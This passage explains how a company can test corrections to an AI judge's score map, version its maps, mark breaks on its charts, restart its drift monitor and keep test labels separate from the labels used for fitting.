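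The test measures how well the correction predicts relative to the old map. If the true share at a score of 4 has fallen to 0.75, the old map is wrong but the correction is worse, so the evidence will tend to favor the old map. In this example, the evidence will tend to favor the correction only if the true share is below about 0.725. When the company is unsure of the size of the change, it can spread its starting stake over several corrections written down beforehand.

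Passing the test doesn't identify the cause either. Choi's calculations and simulations show that a correction designed for one kind of change can appear to be supported when a different kind has occurred, so the company still needs its anchors to distinguish a lenient judge from harder questions.

### Versions, breaks and test labels

Each map needs a version number and a record of the judge's version and prompt, the raters' instructions, the dates of the labels, and the anchor set. Every published figure should come with the version number of the map that produced it. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell a year later whether a figure of 0.60 was based on March's standard or September's.

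When the company adopts a new map, it should mark the break on its charts and publish one month under both versions. In the running example, September would be 0.66 under the old map and 0.58 under the new one. Without the overlap, readers would see an eight-point drop in one month, even though part of the change came from the judge and the raters and the rest may have built up since March.

The monitor has to restart with the new map, because the evidence it has accumulated is against the old one. If each version has a 5% risk of a false alarm, four versions in a year have a combined risk of up to 20%, so a company that refits often may want a stricter alarm level. The new map will also be slightly wrong from the start. After an intercept shift based on 200 labels, its average error has a standard error of 0.014, so the error will usually fall within the monitoring plan's two-point tolerance.

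The company shouldn't test a map on labels that were used to fit it. Schnellinger and colleagues separated the fitting labels from the test labels by date, and the company can do the same each week. When the 50 new labels arrive, it first compares them with the current map's predictions and updates the monitor, and only then adds them to the data for the next refit. The company should also keep some of the anchors hidden from anyone who works on the judge. If engineers rewrite the judge's prompt until its scores match the anchor labels, the anchors will show good agreement regardless of how well the judge scores other items.
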